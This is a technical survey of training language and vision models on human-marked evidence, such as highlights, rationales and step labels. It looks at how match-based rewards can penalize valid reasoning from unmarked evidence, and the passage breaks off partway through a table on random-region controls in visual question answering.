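# Training models to reason from human-marked evidence when other valid routes exist

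## How models are trained on marked evidence, and three ways it can go wrong

Most machine-learning models learn from inputs paired with correct answers, such as a film review with the label "positive", a question with its answer, or a mathematics problem with its final number. The answer alone doesn't show which part of the input justifies it, so since at least 2007 researchers have asked people to mark the reasons as well. An annotator underlines the words that make a review positive, draws a box around the part of a photograph that answers a question, or reads through a worked solution and labels each step. Developers then train a model to use what the annotator marked, or reward it for doing so. This is a problem when more than one valid line of reasoning leads to the answer, because the annotator has usually marked only one.

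A *rationale* is the part of an input, or the written reasons, that a person gives to justify a label or answer. *Marked evidence* is any words, regions, passages or facts that annotators have singled out in this way. The best-known collection of marked evidence in language processing is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which combines seven datasets, including film reviews, clinical trial reports, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and factual claims to check. Under its definition, a rationale should be *sufficient*, meaning that the marked evidence alone is enough to reach the right answer. It need not be *comprehensive*, so it can leave out some of the available evidence.

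Marking enough evidence to support a label can leave much of the evidence unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues hired new annotators to mark everything that supported the label in a sample of the texts. The new annotators marked 19.10% of the text in 50 film reviews, compared with 7.45% under the original marks, and 4.47% in 81 clinical trial reports, compared with 1.38%. The samples are small, but they suggest that the original annotators left more than half of the usable evidence unmarked.

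### Why people mark evidence at all

The main argument for marking evidence concerns the *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no valid bearing on it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to prioritize care for pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowered the risk of readmission to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the data had done well because hospitals gave them better care from the start. A hospital that trusted the model would have put these patients at risk. The paper calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but "right for the right reasons" only if its rules generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

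The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with a small gray patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% on digits without the patch. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant and penalized the network for being sensitive to them, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without the patch.

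That is a strong result for marking, but the marks only identified a patch that was irrelevant to the answer. Most of the methods below instead mark what is relevant and treat everything else as irrelevant. A second experiment by Ross and colleagues shows what can happen when training penalizes a valid rule. They made tiny color images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row. Both rules were correct for every image. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalizing the corners made it learn the other rule, and 50 marked examples (0.2% of the data) were enough if every training batch included some. With few training images, penalizing the corners lowered accuracy. Penalizing everything except the corners raised accuracy, and the network reached 95% with fewer than 100 images, compared with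 almost 10,000 without marks.

Researchers have also applied the shortcut argument to language models that write out their reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) notes that models judged only on final answers regularly reach the correct one by incorrect reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds the safety argument that feedback on each step encourages a model to follow a "human-approved process", which people can inspect more easily.

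### Four places where the marks enter training

The oldest of the methods still in wide use changes the *loss*, the measure of error that a model reduces as it trains. Many language models compute attention, a set of weights over the words of the input. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, build a target by spreading the weight evenly over the words a person marked and giving none to the rest. Training then minimizes

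loss = classification error + λ × KL(human attention ‖ model attention)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's weights are from the target, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Ross and colleagues work on feature importance instead. They calculate how much the prediction would change if each input value changed slightly, and add the square of that sensitivity to the loss wherever an expert has marked the input as irrelevant.

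Another design splits the model in two. The first part learns from human marks which sentences or words to extract, and the second answers using only the extracted text. DeYoung and colleagues tested several models of this type on ERASER.

Marks can also set the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own attempts, a formula or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026), a model lists the passages of a long document that it considers relevant before it answers, and it is rewarded for listing the marked ones. A language model produced these marks, but the reward would be calculated the same way with human marks.

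The remaining method puts labels on reasoning steps. *Outcome supervision* is feedback on the final answer only, and *process supervision* is feedback on the intermediate steps. Either can train a *reward model*, which learns to score another model's outputs. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. Its outcome-supervised reward model learned from whether the final answer matched the reference. Its *process reward model*, which scores each step, learned from human labels of whether the steps so far were correct. Lightman and colleagues did the same on a larger scale and released their 800,000 step labels as PRM800K. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such labels record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path.

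Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly generate labels automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one technique, which samples several continuations from a given step and scores the step by the fraction that reach the reference answer. No person has to approve the route, but a sound step will still score badly if the model writing the continuations cannot reach the answer from it.

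### A question with two routes

To use marks as a target, developers need a measure of overlap. Three are standard:

- precision = marked items the model selected / all items the model selected
- recall = marked items the model selected / all marked items
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), taken as zero when both are zero

Suppose the question is "In which city was the designer of the Halden lighthouse born?" and the text has four sentences.

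1. Marta Lind designed the Halden lighthouse.
2. Lind was born in Bergen.
3. The tower is 31 meters high.
4. A plaque by the door honors the lighthouse's designer, a native of Bergen.

The annotator reads from the top, finds the answer in sentences 1 and 2, marks them and stops. Sentence 4 alone would have supported the answer just as well. Reasoning from it is an *alternative route*, which means valid reasoning to the correct answer from evidence the annotator did not mark.

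| Sentences selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Enough to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |

A model scores zero if it answers from sentence 4, and gets half marks if it picks sentences 1 and 3, which don't mention Bergen. Adding sentence 4 to the marked pair lowers the score by a fifth, even though it strengthens the case for Bergen.

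Texts often contain valid evidence that annotators did not mark. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues collected 185,445 factual claims with evidence sentences from Wikipedia, and advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. For 1% of the data, expert annotators with no time limit then searched for every sentence that could be used as evidence. Measured against the experts, the ordinary annotators had 95.42% precision and 72.36% recall, so nearly everything they marked was good evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly lines from lists of films. Thorne and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring lowers a system's precision when it finds evidence the annotators missed. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports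 that, to address this, annotators reviewed the unmarked evidence that competing systems had retrieved, and the organizers added it to the test set. These additions do not help a model trained on the original marks.

### Matching the marks or judging the evidence

A *match-based reward* depends on how much the model's evidence or steps overlap with the marked ones. A *validity-based reward* depends on whether the model's evidence or steps support the conclusion, even if they differ from the marked ones. In the lighthouse example, the match-based reward is based on the F1 column and the validity-based reward on the last column.

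How much a match-based reward disadvantages the alternative route depends on its design. Chen and colleagues add a bonus for overlap to the reward for the answer. With their settings, and with the reward for a correct answer scaled to 1, a correct answer from the marked passages gets 2, a correct answer from entirely unmarked passages gets 1, and a wrong answer with perfect overlap gets 0.1. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to check claims, is much stricter. He and colleagues worry that a model will call a claim supported after checking only part of it, so they multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a factor that is zero unless the model has found more than half of the marked evidence. They call this factor a "validity weight", although it measures overlap. By their formula, a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict from the marked evidence gets 4, and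 a wrong verdict with all the marked evidence gets 2. A correct verdict from unmarked evidence gets only the 1 point for proper formatting, the same as a wrong verdict backed by nothing relevant.

Both projects use a training method that compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If most attempts in the group match the marked evidence, a correct attempt that uses another route scores below the average. Training then makes that attempt less likely, rather than just giving it no bonus.

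He and colleagues tested training without the weight. After about sixty training steps, one of their two models covered the marked evidence less and less often, which they took as a sign that it had learned a shortcut. They may be right, but a sound alternative route would also count as a failure on the two measures they report for this test, coverage and a form of accuracy that requires all the marked evidence.

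Step-by-step rewards also differ in whether they judge validity or agreement with a reference. Human step labels are meant to measure validity, since the annotator judges the step the model wrote. *StructReward* (2026) instead matches the model's steps to those in a reference solution and gives no reward for unmatched steps. It states that the result measures agreement with the reference, "not general semantic correctness".

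Several recent systems try to allow for other routes. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) scores science problems against several reference solutions, and a model need only be close to one of them. This protects only the routes someone has written down. *SEEDS* (2026) trains a search agent with a reward for opening marked documents and a penalty for opening useless ones, but treats an unmarked document as neutral if it contains the answer. Under that rule, sentence 4 would receive neither a penalty nor a reward. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) rewards each piece of evidence according to how much it raises the estimated value of what the model has collected so far. Sentence 4 would receive full credit. Sentence 1 would receive almost none when first added, because it is useless without sentence 2, so the method also checks at the end how much value the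 collection would lose without each item.

At least one experiment has compared the two kinds of reward directly. In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a model to recognize AI-generated images and point to the flaws that give them away. Because reference marks can be incomplete, they had three people judge each of a large set of proposed flaws as valid or invalid, and trained a verifier on the votes. The verifier can then score a flaw that no annotator marked. With the match-based reward alone, accuracy was 0.986 and overlap with the marked regions was 0.252. With the verifier alone, accuracy was 0.984 and overlap was 0.195. An equal mix had the highest accuracy, 0.992, with overlap of 0.311. Removing the match-based reward barely lowered accuracy, but accuracy with another mix fell to 0.910, so the results vary too much to rank the two rewards. Because the verifier learned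 from human votes, this sort of validity-based reward will also fail on any kind of flaw that people consistently fail to recognize.

### Agreement with people and reliance by the model

Overlap with human marks does not show whether the model used the evidence it selected. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often conflate. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in work on marked evidence means how closely it agrees with the reasons they would give. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to be plausible, but that training does not make it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,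 along with a persuasive explanation that had no part in producing it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human reference labels, because those labels reflect what people think the model should do.

On this view, much of the field's apparent success is in producing plausible explanations. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) found that human judges preferred the explanations of a model trained on rationales to those of a model trained without them. This finding is useful for people who read the explanations, but it does not show whether the model relies on the evidence those explanations highlight.

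To get at reliance, DeYoung and colleagues delete text and watch the model's confidence in its original answer:

- comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with the rationale removed
- sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. The sufficiency score is about the model's confidence, whereas elsewhere "sufficient" means that the evidence is enough to reach the right answer. On a set of commonsense questions, attention weights agreed with human marks better than LIME, a method that estimates the importance of words by varying the input, but were less faithful. Attention scored 0.606 on a measure of ranking agreement, against 0.544 for LIME. Removing the words that attention ranked highly lowered the model's confidence by 0.080, against 0.223 for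 LIME.

These tests can mislead when a text supports the answer in more than one way. If a model answers the lighthouse question from sentences 1 and 2 and a researcher deletes them, the model can switch to sentence 4 and remain just as confident. The comprehensiveness score would then be near zero even though the explanation was faithful. Redundant evidence is one reason to agree with DeYoung and colleagues that how to measure faithfulness is an open problem.

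### Three predictions and a control

The worries about marked evidence are worth stating as predictions, because each could turn out to be false in a given setting.

A model loses reward when it reasons correctly from evidence that people did not mark. This follows directly from how a strict match-based reward is calculated, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens and whether training then stops the model from using such routes. The prediction is wrong if, among answers that independent graders accept, those that follow the marks and those that don't score equally well.

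Training on marks can reduce accuracy when the marks omit useful evidence. To test for this, one can train the same model with and without marks and compare the results on cases where the omitted evidence bears on the answer. If the model trained with marks does as well on those cases, the omission did no harm. Ross and colleagues' experiment with color images shows that harm is possible when training data are scarce, though their setting is far simpler than any real task.

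Training can raise a model's agreement with the marks without changing what the model relies on. Evidence against this would be deletion tests, or something better, showing that the model's answers depend more on the marked evidence after training than before. The risk depends heavily on the model's design. In one ERASER experiment, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, training an extract-then-answer model on human marks raised its word-level F1 with those marks from 0.379 to 0.692, but raised its task score only from 0.903 to 0.917. The answering part of that model sees only the extract, so what it relies on must have changed as agreement rose. A model that reads the whole text and then lists its evidence could learn to list the marked passages while still relying on others.

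Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that the annotators' choices caused it. Ross and colleagues mention that penalizing a network's sensitivity to all of its inputs, without using expert knowledge, can improve generalization by itself. An extra loss term may help just by making the model less erratic. The *irrelevant-mark control* tests for this by replacing the human marks with random or wrong ones and keeping the rest of the training the same. Researchers have done this with random image regions. If the model improves just as much, the content of the marks did not produce the gain. If the human marks do better, their content matters, but the model may still ignore sound evidence that nobody marked.

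## Highlighted words and sentences in text classification

Training on highlighted text started with film reviews. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 1,800 reviews in which one of them had highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about eight or nine per review. For each phrase, they made a copy of the review with the phrase deleted and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy:

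score of the full review − score without the phrase ≥ μ

The score measures how strongly the classifier favors the correct label, and μ is a margin that the researchers tuned. The classifier could break the rule, but incurred a penalty for doing so. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. It reached 91.7% when only half of those reviews were highlighted.

This rule allows alternative routes. Each highlighted phrase must have some influence on the classifier's decision, but the classifier can still use the rest of the review. This suits the data, because the annotators' guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything."

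### The supervised rationale model

Later designs are stricter. The supervised rationale model is the extract-then-answer design from the previous section, trained to extract the text that people highlighted. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) built a four-step version from two copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

1. The extractor reads the whole text and gives each word a value near 1 (keep) or near 0 (drop).
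2. The mask blanks out the dropped words.
3. The predictor reads what remains and chooses a label.
4. Training adjusts the extractor and the predictor together to reduce a single loss.

loss = label error + (λ / L) × Σ disagreement between the human mark and the extractor's mark on word i

L is the number of words, the sum runs over all of them, and λ sets how much the highlight counts relative to the label. When there are no human highlights, researchers replace the second term with a penalty on the amount of text kept.

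In the lighthouse question, the highlight term of this loss penalizes sentence 4, an alternative route that fully answers the question, more than it penalizes selecting nothing. The four sentences contain 30 words, and the annotator marked the 11 words in sentences 1 and 2. If each word on which the extractor and the annotator differ counts as one error, an extractor that picks sentence 4 makes 24 errors, because it misses 11 marked words and adds 13 unmarked ones. An extractor that picks nothing makes only 11. The label error still favors text that contains the answer.

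### How much the highlights tell a trained model

Carton and colleagues used three datasets. MultiRC has 32,091 examples, each with a text, a question and a proposed answer that is true or false. Its highlights are two to four sentences long. Their version of FEVER pairs 76,051 Wikipedia extracts with claims and highlights one continuous passage in each extract, although the original data list alternative sets of evidence for some claims. e-SNLI has 568,939 pairs of short sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators highlighted single words in these pairs.

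Before training any models on the highlights, the researchers checked whether the highlighted words contained useful information. They trained BERT on full texts and then tested it on those words alone. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74% on MultiRC, stayed about the same on FEVER, and fell on e-SNLI.

This test can underestimate the value of a highlight, because a model trained on whole texts has never seen one with most of the words missing. Training the model on highlighted extracts as well solves that problem but introduces *label leakage*, in which the choice of highlighted words reveals the label. After such training, accuracy on the e-SNLI highlights was close to 100%. The e-SNLI annotators had followed different instructions for different labels, so the model could probably infer the label from the pattern of marks. If annotators mark only the second sentence for one label, for example,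 a model can recognize that label without understanding either sentence. Carton and colleagues conclude that the potential benefit lies between the results of the two tests, which makes it large for MultiRC, small for FEVER and unclear for e-SNLI.

They also corrupted the highlights to see which errors hurt accuracy most. On MultiRC, they could delete about 40% of the highlighted words at random before the model did worse than it had with the full text. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the model needed more than 90% of the highlighted words to match its full-text accuracy. Missing words generally hurt accuracy more than extra ones, though the order reversed on e-SNLI when the model had trained on extracts. The loss above penalizes both kinds of error equally.

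### Highlights that led to wrong answers

In 26% of the MultiRC cases, BERT gave the wrong answer when it saw only the highlight. Carton and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on these cases would have been 27% with the full text, and that the highlights lowered it to 0%. The 0% is true by definition, since the group contains only cases the model got wrong from the highlight. The 27% means that the highlight turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all cases (27% of 26%). Overall accuracy rose by about 6 points, so highlights must also have turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 13% of all cases.

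Several things could explain the 7% besides the model having found an alternative route that the highlight left out. The annotator may have omitted a sentence that the answer depends on, or the gaps in the text may have confused the model. The model may also have used a shortcut in the full text or guessed correctly, which happens half the time when the choice is between true and false.

An alternative route exists only if the unmarked text makes a complete and valid case by itself, so an insufficient highlight is not evidence of one. To establish that, someone would have to read the unmarked text, judge whether it supports the answer, and then check that the model relied on it. Carton and colleagues did not do this, so their harmful highlights don't show how often training penalizes valid reasoning.

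One of their FEVER examples shows how an insufficient highlight can still mislead training. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. Pictures. The text mentions an agreement to make films with Warner Bros., and adds that Legendary has been a subsidiary of the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016. The annotator did not highlight the part about Wanda, which is the best evidence against the claim. An extractor trained to match the highlight would lose points for selecting it. (One of the researchers' models did select it, but still judged that the text supported the claim.)

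Alternative routes are probably more common in reviews. Carton and colleagues note that all three of their datasets ask about a specific question or claim, whereas opinions tend to appear throughout a text. An experiment by Zaidan and colleagues also suggests this. They trained one classifier on the highlighted phrases alone and another on reviews with those phrases removed. The second classifier did better, though neither matched one trained on whole reviews. The unmarked text was clearly useful, but some of its value could have come from shortcuts, such as the names of popular actors.

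### Looser matching works better

Carton and colleagues tried four changes to the supervised rationale model. They gave highlighted words up to five times the weight of other words in the loss, which increased the penalty for missing one. They made the extractor keep or drop whole sentences. They gave the predictor the full text, with a tag on each word showing whether the extractor had marked it as important. Finally, they tried *selective supervision*, which ignores a human highlight during training if the predictor gets the wrong answer from it.

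| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on labels only | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Extractor and predictor, no human highlights | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Extractor and predictor, word-by-word matching | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best version with the changes | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Word-by-word matching did worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets. The extract-then-answer design contributed to this, because it lowered accuracy even without the highlights. Compared with the same design without highlights, matching made almost no difference to accuracy on MultiRC, raised it on FEVER and lowered it on e-SNLI.

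The best versions beat ordinary BERT by about 3 points on MultiRC, 1 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, where the difference was not statistically significant. None of them used selective supervision, so the gains came from the other changes. Selective supervision had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, probably because it left the extractor with fewer highlights to learn from. Some of the improvement may reflect a wider search, since the best MultiRC and FEVER models were chosen from 72 versions and the word-by-word models from only three. But in a regression across all the versions, extra weight on highlighted words also raised accuracy on both datasets.

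The best MultiRC model matched the highlights quite loosely. It found 78% of the highlighted words, up from 53% with word-by-word matching, but more than half of the words it selected were not highlighted. In the lighthouse example, a fivefold weight raises the penalty for picking nothing from 11 to 55, while the penalty for picking sentences 1, 2 and 4 stays at 13. The extractor can therefore keep sentence 4 as additional support, but picking it alone, as a separate route, would bring a penalty of 68.

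Carton and colleagues acknowledge that tagging words instead of hiding them gives less assurance that the predictor uses the words tagged as important, because it can read all the others too. The gain on MultiRC didn't depend on this change, since a version that still hid the dropped words reached 71.0%.

### Gains on unfamiliar data and with few labels

Other researchers have had more success with e-SNLI by leaving the text visible and training only the model's attention. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) trained three of the twelve sets of attention weights in BERT's last layer to focus on words that annotators had highlighted or used in written explanations. Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy on the standard test rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. It rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on MNLI, a similar task with texts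 from other sources, and by 1.6 points on HANS, which is designed to defeat common shortcuts. Accuracy did not improve on ANLI, which people wrote to be especially difficult for models.

As an irrelevant-mark control, Stacey and colleagues also shuffled the target attention among the words of each sentence and retrained the model. Accuracy fell to 89.50%, below that of the model with no attention training, so the gain did not come just from the extra loss term. It also did not come just from dividing attention differently between the two sentences, because shuffling within each sentence preserved that division.

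The control with random marks does not rule out that marking every noun and verb might have worked as well as the annotators' choices. Random marks often fall on words like "the", and ordinary BERT already gave a lot of attention to such words and to punctuation. A control that marked every noun and verb would show whether the annotators' judgment about particular words mattered.

Highlights can also help when labels are scarce, though not necessarily as a direct target for the model's attention. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to judge what hotel reviews said about location, cleanliness and service. They had 200 highlighted reviews for each topic and a model already trained on tens of thousands of beer reviews. Average accuracy was 84.9% without the highlights and 85.2% with attention trained to match them, though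 accuracy on service fell. Average accuracy rose to 90.0% when the target was instead the attention of a model trained on many more labeled hotel reviews.

Developers with only 200 labeled reviews don't have such a target, so Bao and colleagues used the beer reviews to train a system that converts highlights into attention. If an annotator highlights "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", the system gives most of the weight to "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom". With converted highlights, average accuracy was 88.4%. A classifier trained without highlights needed between 800 and 3,100 labeled reviews, depending on the topic, to do as well. Zaidan and colleagues had found that highlighting roughly doubles the time an annotator spends on a review, so highlighting 200 reviews would take about as long as labeling 400. Copying the highlights directly gained almost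 nothing, so the improvement came from treating them as clues to what mattered.

### What a capable model can still learn from an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, suggest that gains are often small because a model may already know what an explanation would add, or be able to work it out from the examples. To study this, they designed a task in which explanations contain information that is hard to get any other way. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one particular number appears more often than another. A code at the start of the list determines which two numbers to compare. The task had 500 main codes with ten training examples each, and the explanations listed the numbers that went with each code.

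Without explanations, the model's accuracy was about 62%. Ten times as much training data raised it to 87%. When the model could instead look up explanations from other examples with the same code, accuracy passed 98%. With only a few codes to learn, the model did just as well without explanations. The lookup method brought no improvement on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relationships between people or things.

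Another experiment by Hase and Bansal weakens the argument that explanations steer models away from shortcuts. They arranged the training data so that an irrelevant pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the correct pair, and gave the model an explanation that named only the correct pair. Accuracy was about 75% on test data where the two pairs often disagreed, which is about what a model using both pairs would score. Naming the correct pair failed even when the irrelevant pair was an unreliable guide in training. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would. Their model received the explanation as part of its input, so the result does not apply directly to methods that build the marks into the loss.

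If models gain less from explanations as they become more capable, highlights should help newer models less. Consistent with this, Stacey and colleagues found that attention training removed about 4% of BERT's errors on the standard test but only about 1% of those made by DeBERTa, a stronger model. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 92.59% to 92.69%.

Recent work on large language models tends to study written rationales instead of highlights, and its results are also mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares several ways of adding rationales to training. Only one, which calculates separate losses for the label and the rationale, consistently beat training on labels alone. It worked best when the two losses had equal weight. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports considerable gains on some difficult tasks, but smaller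 gains or worse performance on easier ones.

Most of the older accuracy figures come from BERT or smaller models, on tasks that a large language model may need little help with, so they are a poor guide to how much highlights would improve a current model. The concern about alternative routes is less dated, because it depends more on the training loss than on the model.

### Explanations that people prefer

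Developers may want to train on highlights even if accuracy doesn't improve, because people have to read and check the model's explanations. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, judges compared two models, one of them trained on highlights, by looking at the three sentences each had weighted most heavily in 166 film reviews that both had classified correctly. The judges preferred the sentences from the model trained on highlights in 43% of cases, preferred the other model's in 20%, and rated them equal in 36%.

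The researchers also looked at reviews that both models had misclassified. The model trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other model picked more that supported the right one. The researchers had too few cases to be confident about this. If the pattern holds, developers would have to choose which kind of sentence they want a model to pick. Sentences that support the wrong label may accurately reflect what the model relied on, but sentences that contradict it would make the mistake easier for a person to spot.

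*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* trained attention on highlights in two datasets, one about whether people or events help or harm others (GFBF) and one about opinions in news articles (MPQA). When the model had to choose only the type of relation, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. The researchers also tested reliance more directly by finding the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence and checking how highly it ranked by attention.

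On GFBF, training made attention a better guide to what the model relied on, moving the most influential word from about eighth place to second when words were ranked by attention, on average. On MPQA, the most influential word ranked about 17th even after training, and by a related measure the attention was a worse guide than a random ordering. Yet people preferred the trained attention in 35% of comparisons and the untrained in 18%. The MPQA model had learned to produce a pattern that people found convincing without relying on the words it emphasized.

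The researchers suspect that the MPQA highlights were too long and included words the model didn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Redundant words also make a deletion test like this one less reliable.

### Different annotators, different highlights

Each of these methods depends on who did the highlighting. When Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators, the least thorough marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80% of the phrases the least thorough chose, but the least thorough marked at least part of only 40% of the phrases the most thorough chose. A model trained to match the shorter set would be penalized for selecting most of what the most thorough annotator considered good evidence.

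In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) looked for systematic differences between the highlights of six equal groups, made up of older and younger Black, Latino and white annotators. Each of the 744 annotators chose a label for a text and then marked the words that supported it. The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 texts that all six groups had labeled the same way, and still found differences. On sentiment tasks, the highlights of young Black annotators agreed least with those of the other groups.

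For example, one common-sense question in the study asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the correct option is "bus depot". One person might mark "people standing" and another "a line outside". Both highlights are a reasonable basis for the answer, but they have no words in common.

Jakobsen and colleagues then estimated which words 16 language models relied on after training on labels without the highlights. On sentiment tasks, these words generally overlapped more with the highlights of older annotators than with those of younger annotators from the same ethnic group, and the researchers conclude that the models align best with older and white annotators. The differences were modest, with an average overlap score (F1) of 0.29 and an average gap of 0.054 between the best- and worst-matched groups. On the common-sense questions, the models showed no large group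 differences. Only one person from each group marked each text, so some of the disagreement on any given text reflects differences between individuals rather than groups.

Larger models generally classified the texts more accurately, but in most comparisons the words they picked overlapped less with people's highlights. The larger models may have found valid evidence that people did not mark, or better shortcuts, and overlap scores don't show which. Training on one group's highlights would push a model toward that group's way of reading, even where every group agrees on the answer. Hiring experts might not solve this, since lawyers also disagree about which facts decide a case.

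## Image regions marked by people in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, such as "What color are the bananas?" Models can often do well without using the picture much. If the training data mostly show yellow bananas, a model can learn to answer "yellow" from the question alone, and it will then give the same answer about green ones. To prevent this, researchers trained models to rely on the regions of a picture that people had found useful. This raised accuracy, but other researchers raised it just as much by using random regions.

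### A test with shifted answers

The usual test for this shortcut is VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors). It rearranges an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For questions beginning "What sport", for example, the usual answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. Among yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test. A model that has learned the training frequencies will do badly.

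Most experiments on this test used UpDn, a model from 2018 that is small by current standards. An object detector first picks out regions of the picture, typically 36, and describes each with 2,048 numbers. UpDn weights the regions according to the question and then chooses an answer from a fixed list.

### How HINT and SCR use the marks

The human marks came from an earlier study, in which people saw a blurred picture with a question and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used these maps, which cover about 6% of the questions, in a method called HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning). HINT gives each region a score:

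human importance = attention inside / (attention inside + attention outside)

Both quantities are averages per pixel, so a region scores above 0.5 if people sharpened it more than the rest of the picture.

To estimate what the model relies on, HINT and SCR, a method described below, calculate how sensitive an answer is to each region:

S(a, vᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂P(a) / ∂vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ is the list of numbers describing region i, vᵢⱼ is the jth number in that list, and P(a) is the model's score for answer a. Sensitivity is how quickly that score rises as all the numbers in vᵢ increase together. It measures reliance imperfectly, because positive and negative effects can cancel out and leave an influential region with a sensitivity near zero.

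HINT then compares the regions in pairs. When the model's sensitivities rank a pair in the opposite order from people, HINT adds the gap between the two sensitivities to the loss. This raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%.

Training the model's attention weights to match the same maps did not help, with accuracy at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the later layers of the network need not use the regions that attention selects. They also hid regions one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the model's answer. This ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with sensitivity but only 0.10 with attention. Attention training had made the model's attention resemble the human maps without making its answers depend on the marked regions.

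*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) addressed a different mistake. When asked "What is the man eating?", the UpDn model focused on the banana in the picture but answered "hot dog", a much more common answer in training. The paper's method, SCR, starts from a set of six objects that people probably considered important. It penalizes the model if any object outside the set influences the correct answer more than the most influential object inside it. It also penalizes the model if that most influential object supports a wrong answer that the model currently scores above the correct one.

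Wu and Mooney tried three ways to choose the six objects. Accuracy was 49.1% with human attention maps, 49.5% with nouns from people's written explanations, and 48.5% with nouns from the question and answer, a method that requires no human explanations. Using human explanations therefore improved accuracy by at most one point, an early sign that they were not contributing much.

Both methods can penalize an alternative route. Suppose the question is "Is it raining?" and a person sharpens the open umbrellas before answering "yes". A model could also answer from the ripples in a puddle, which are arguably better evidence. HINT penalizes the model for ranking the puddle above the umbrellas. SCR is looser, because it penalizes the model only if the puddle contributes more than every marked object.

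### Random regions did just as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran the irrelevant-mark control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained UpDn with HINT and SCR on the human importance scores, on inverted scores (one minus the human score), and on random scores. They kept the random scores fixed in one version and redrew them for every pass through the data in another. Without either method, UpDn scored 84.0% on the training questions and 40.1% on the test questions. The table gives averages over five runs.

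| Regions | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
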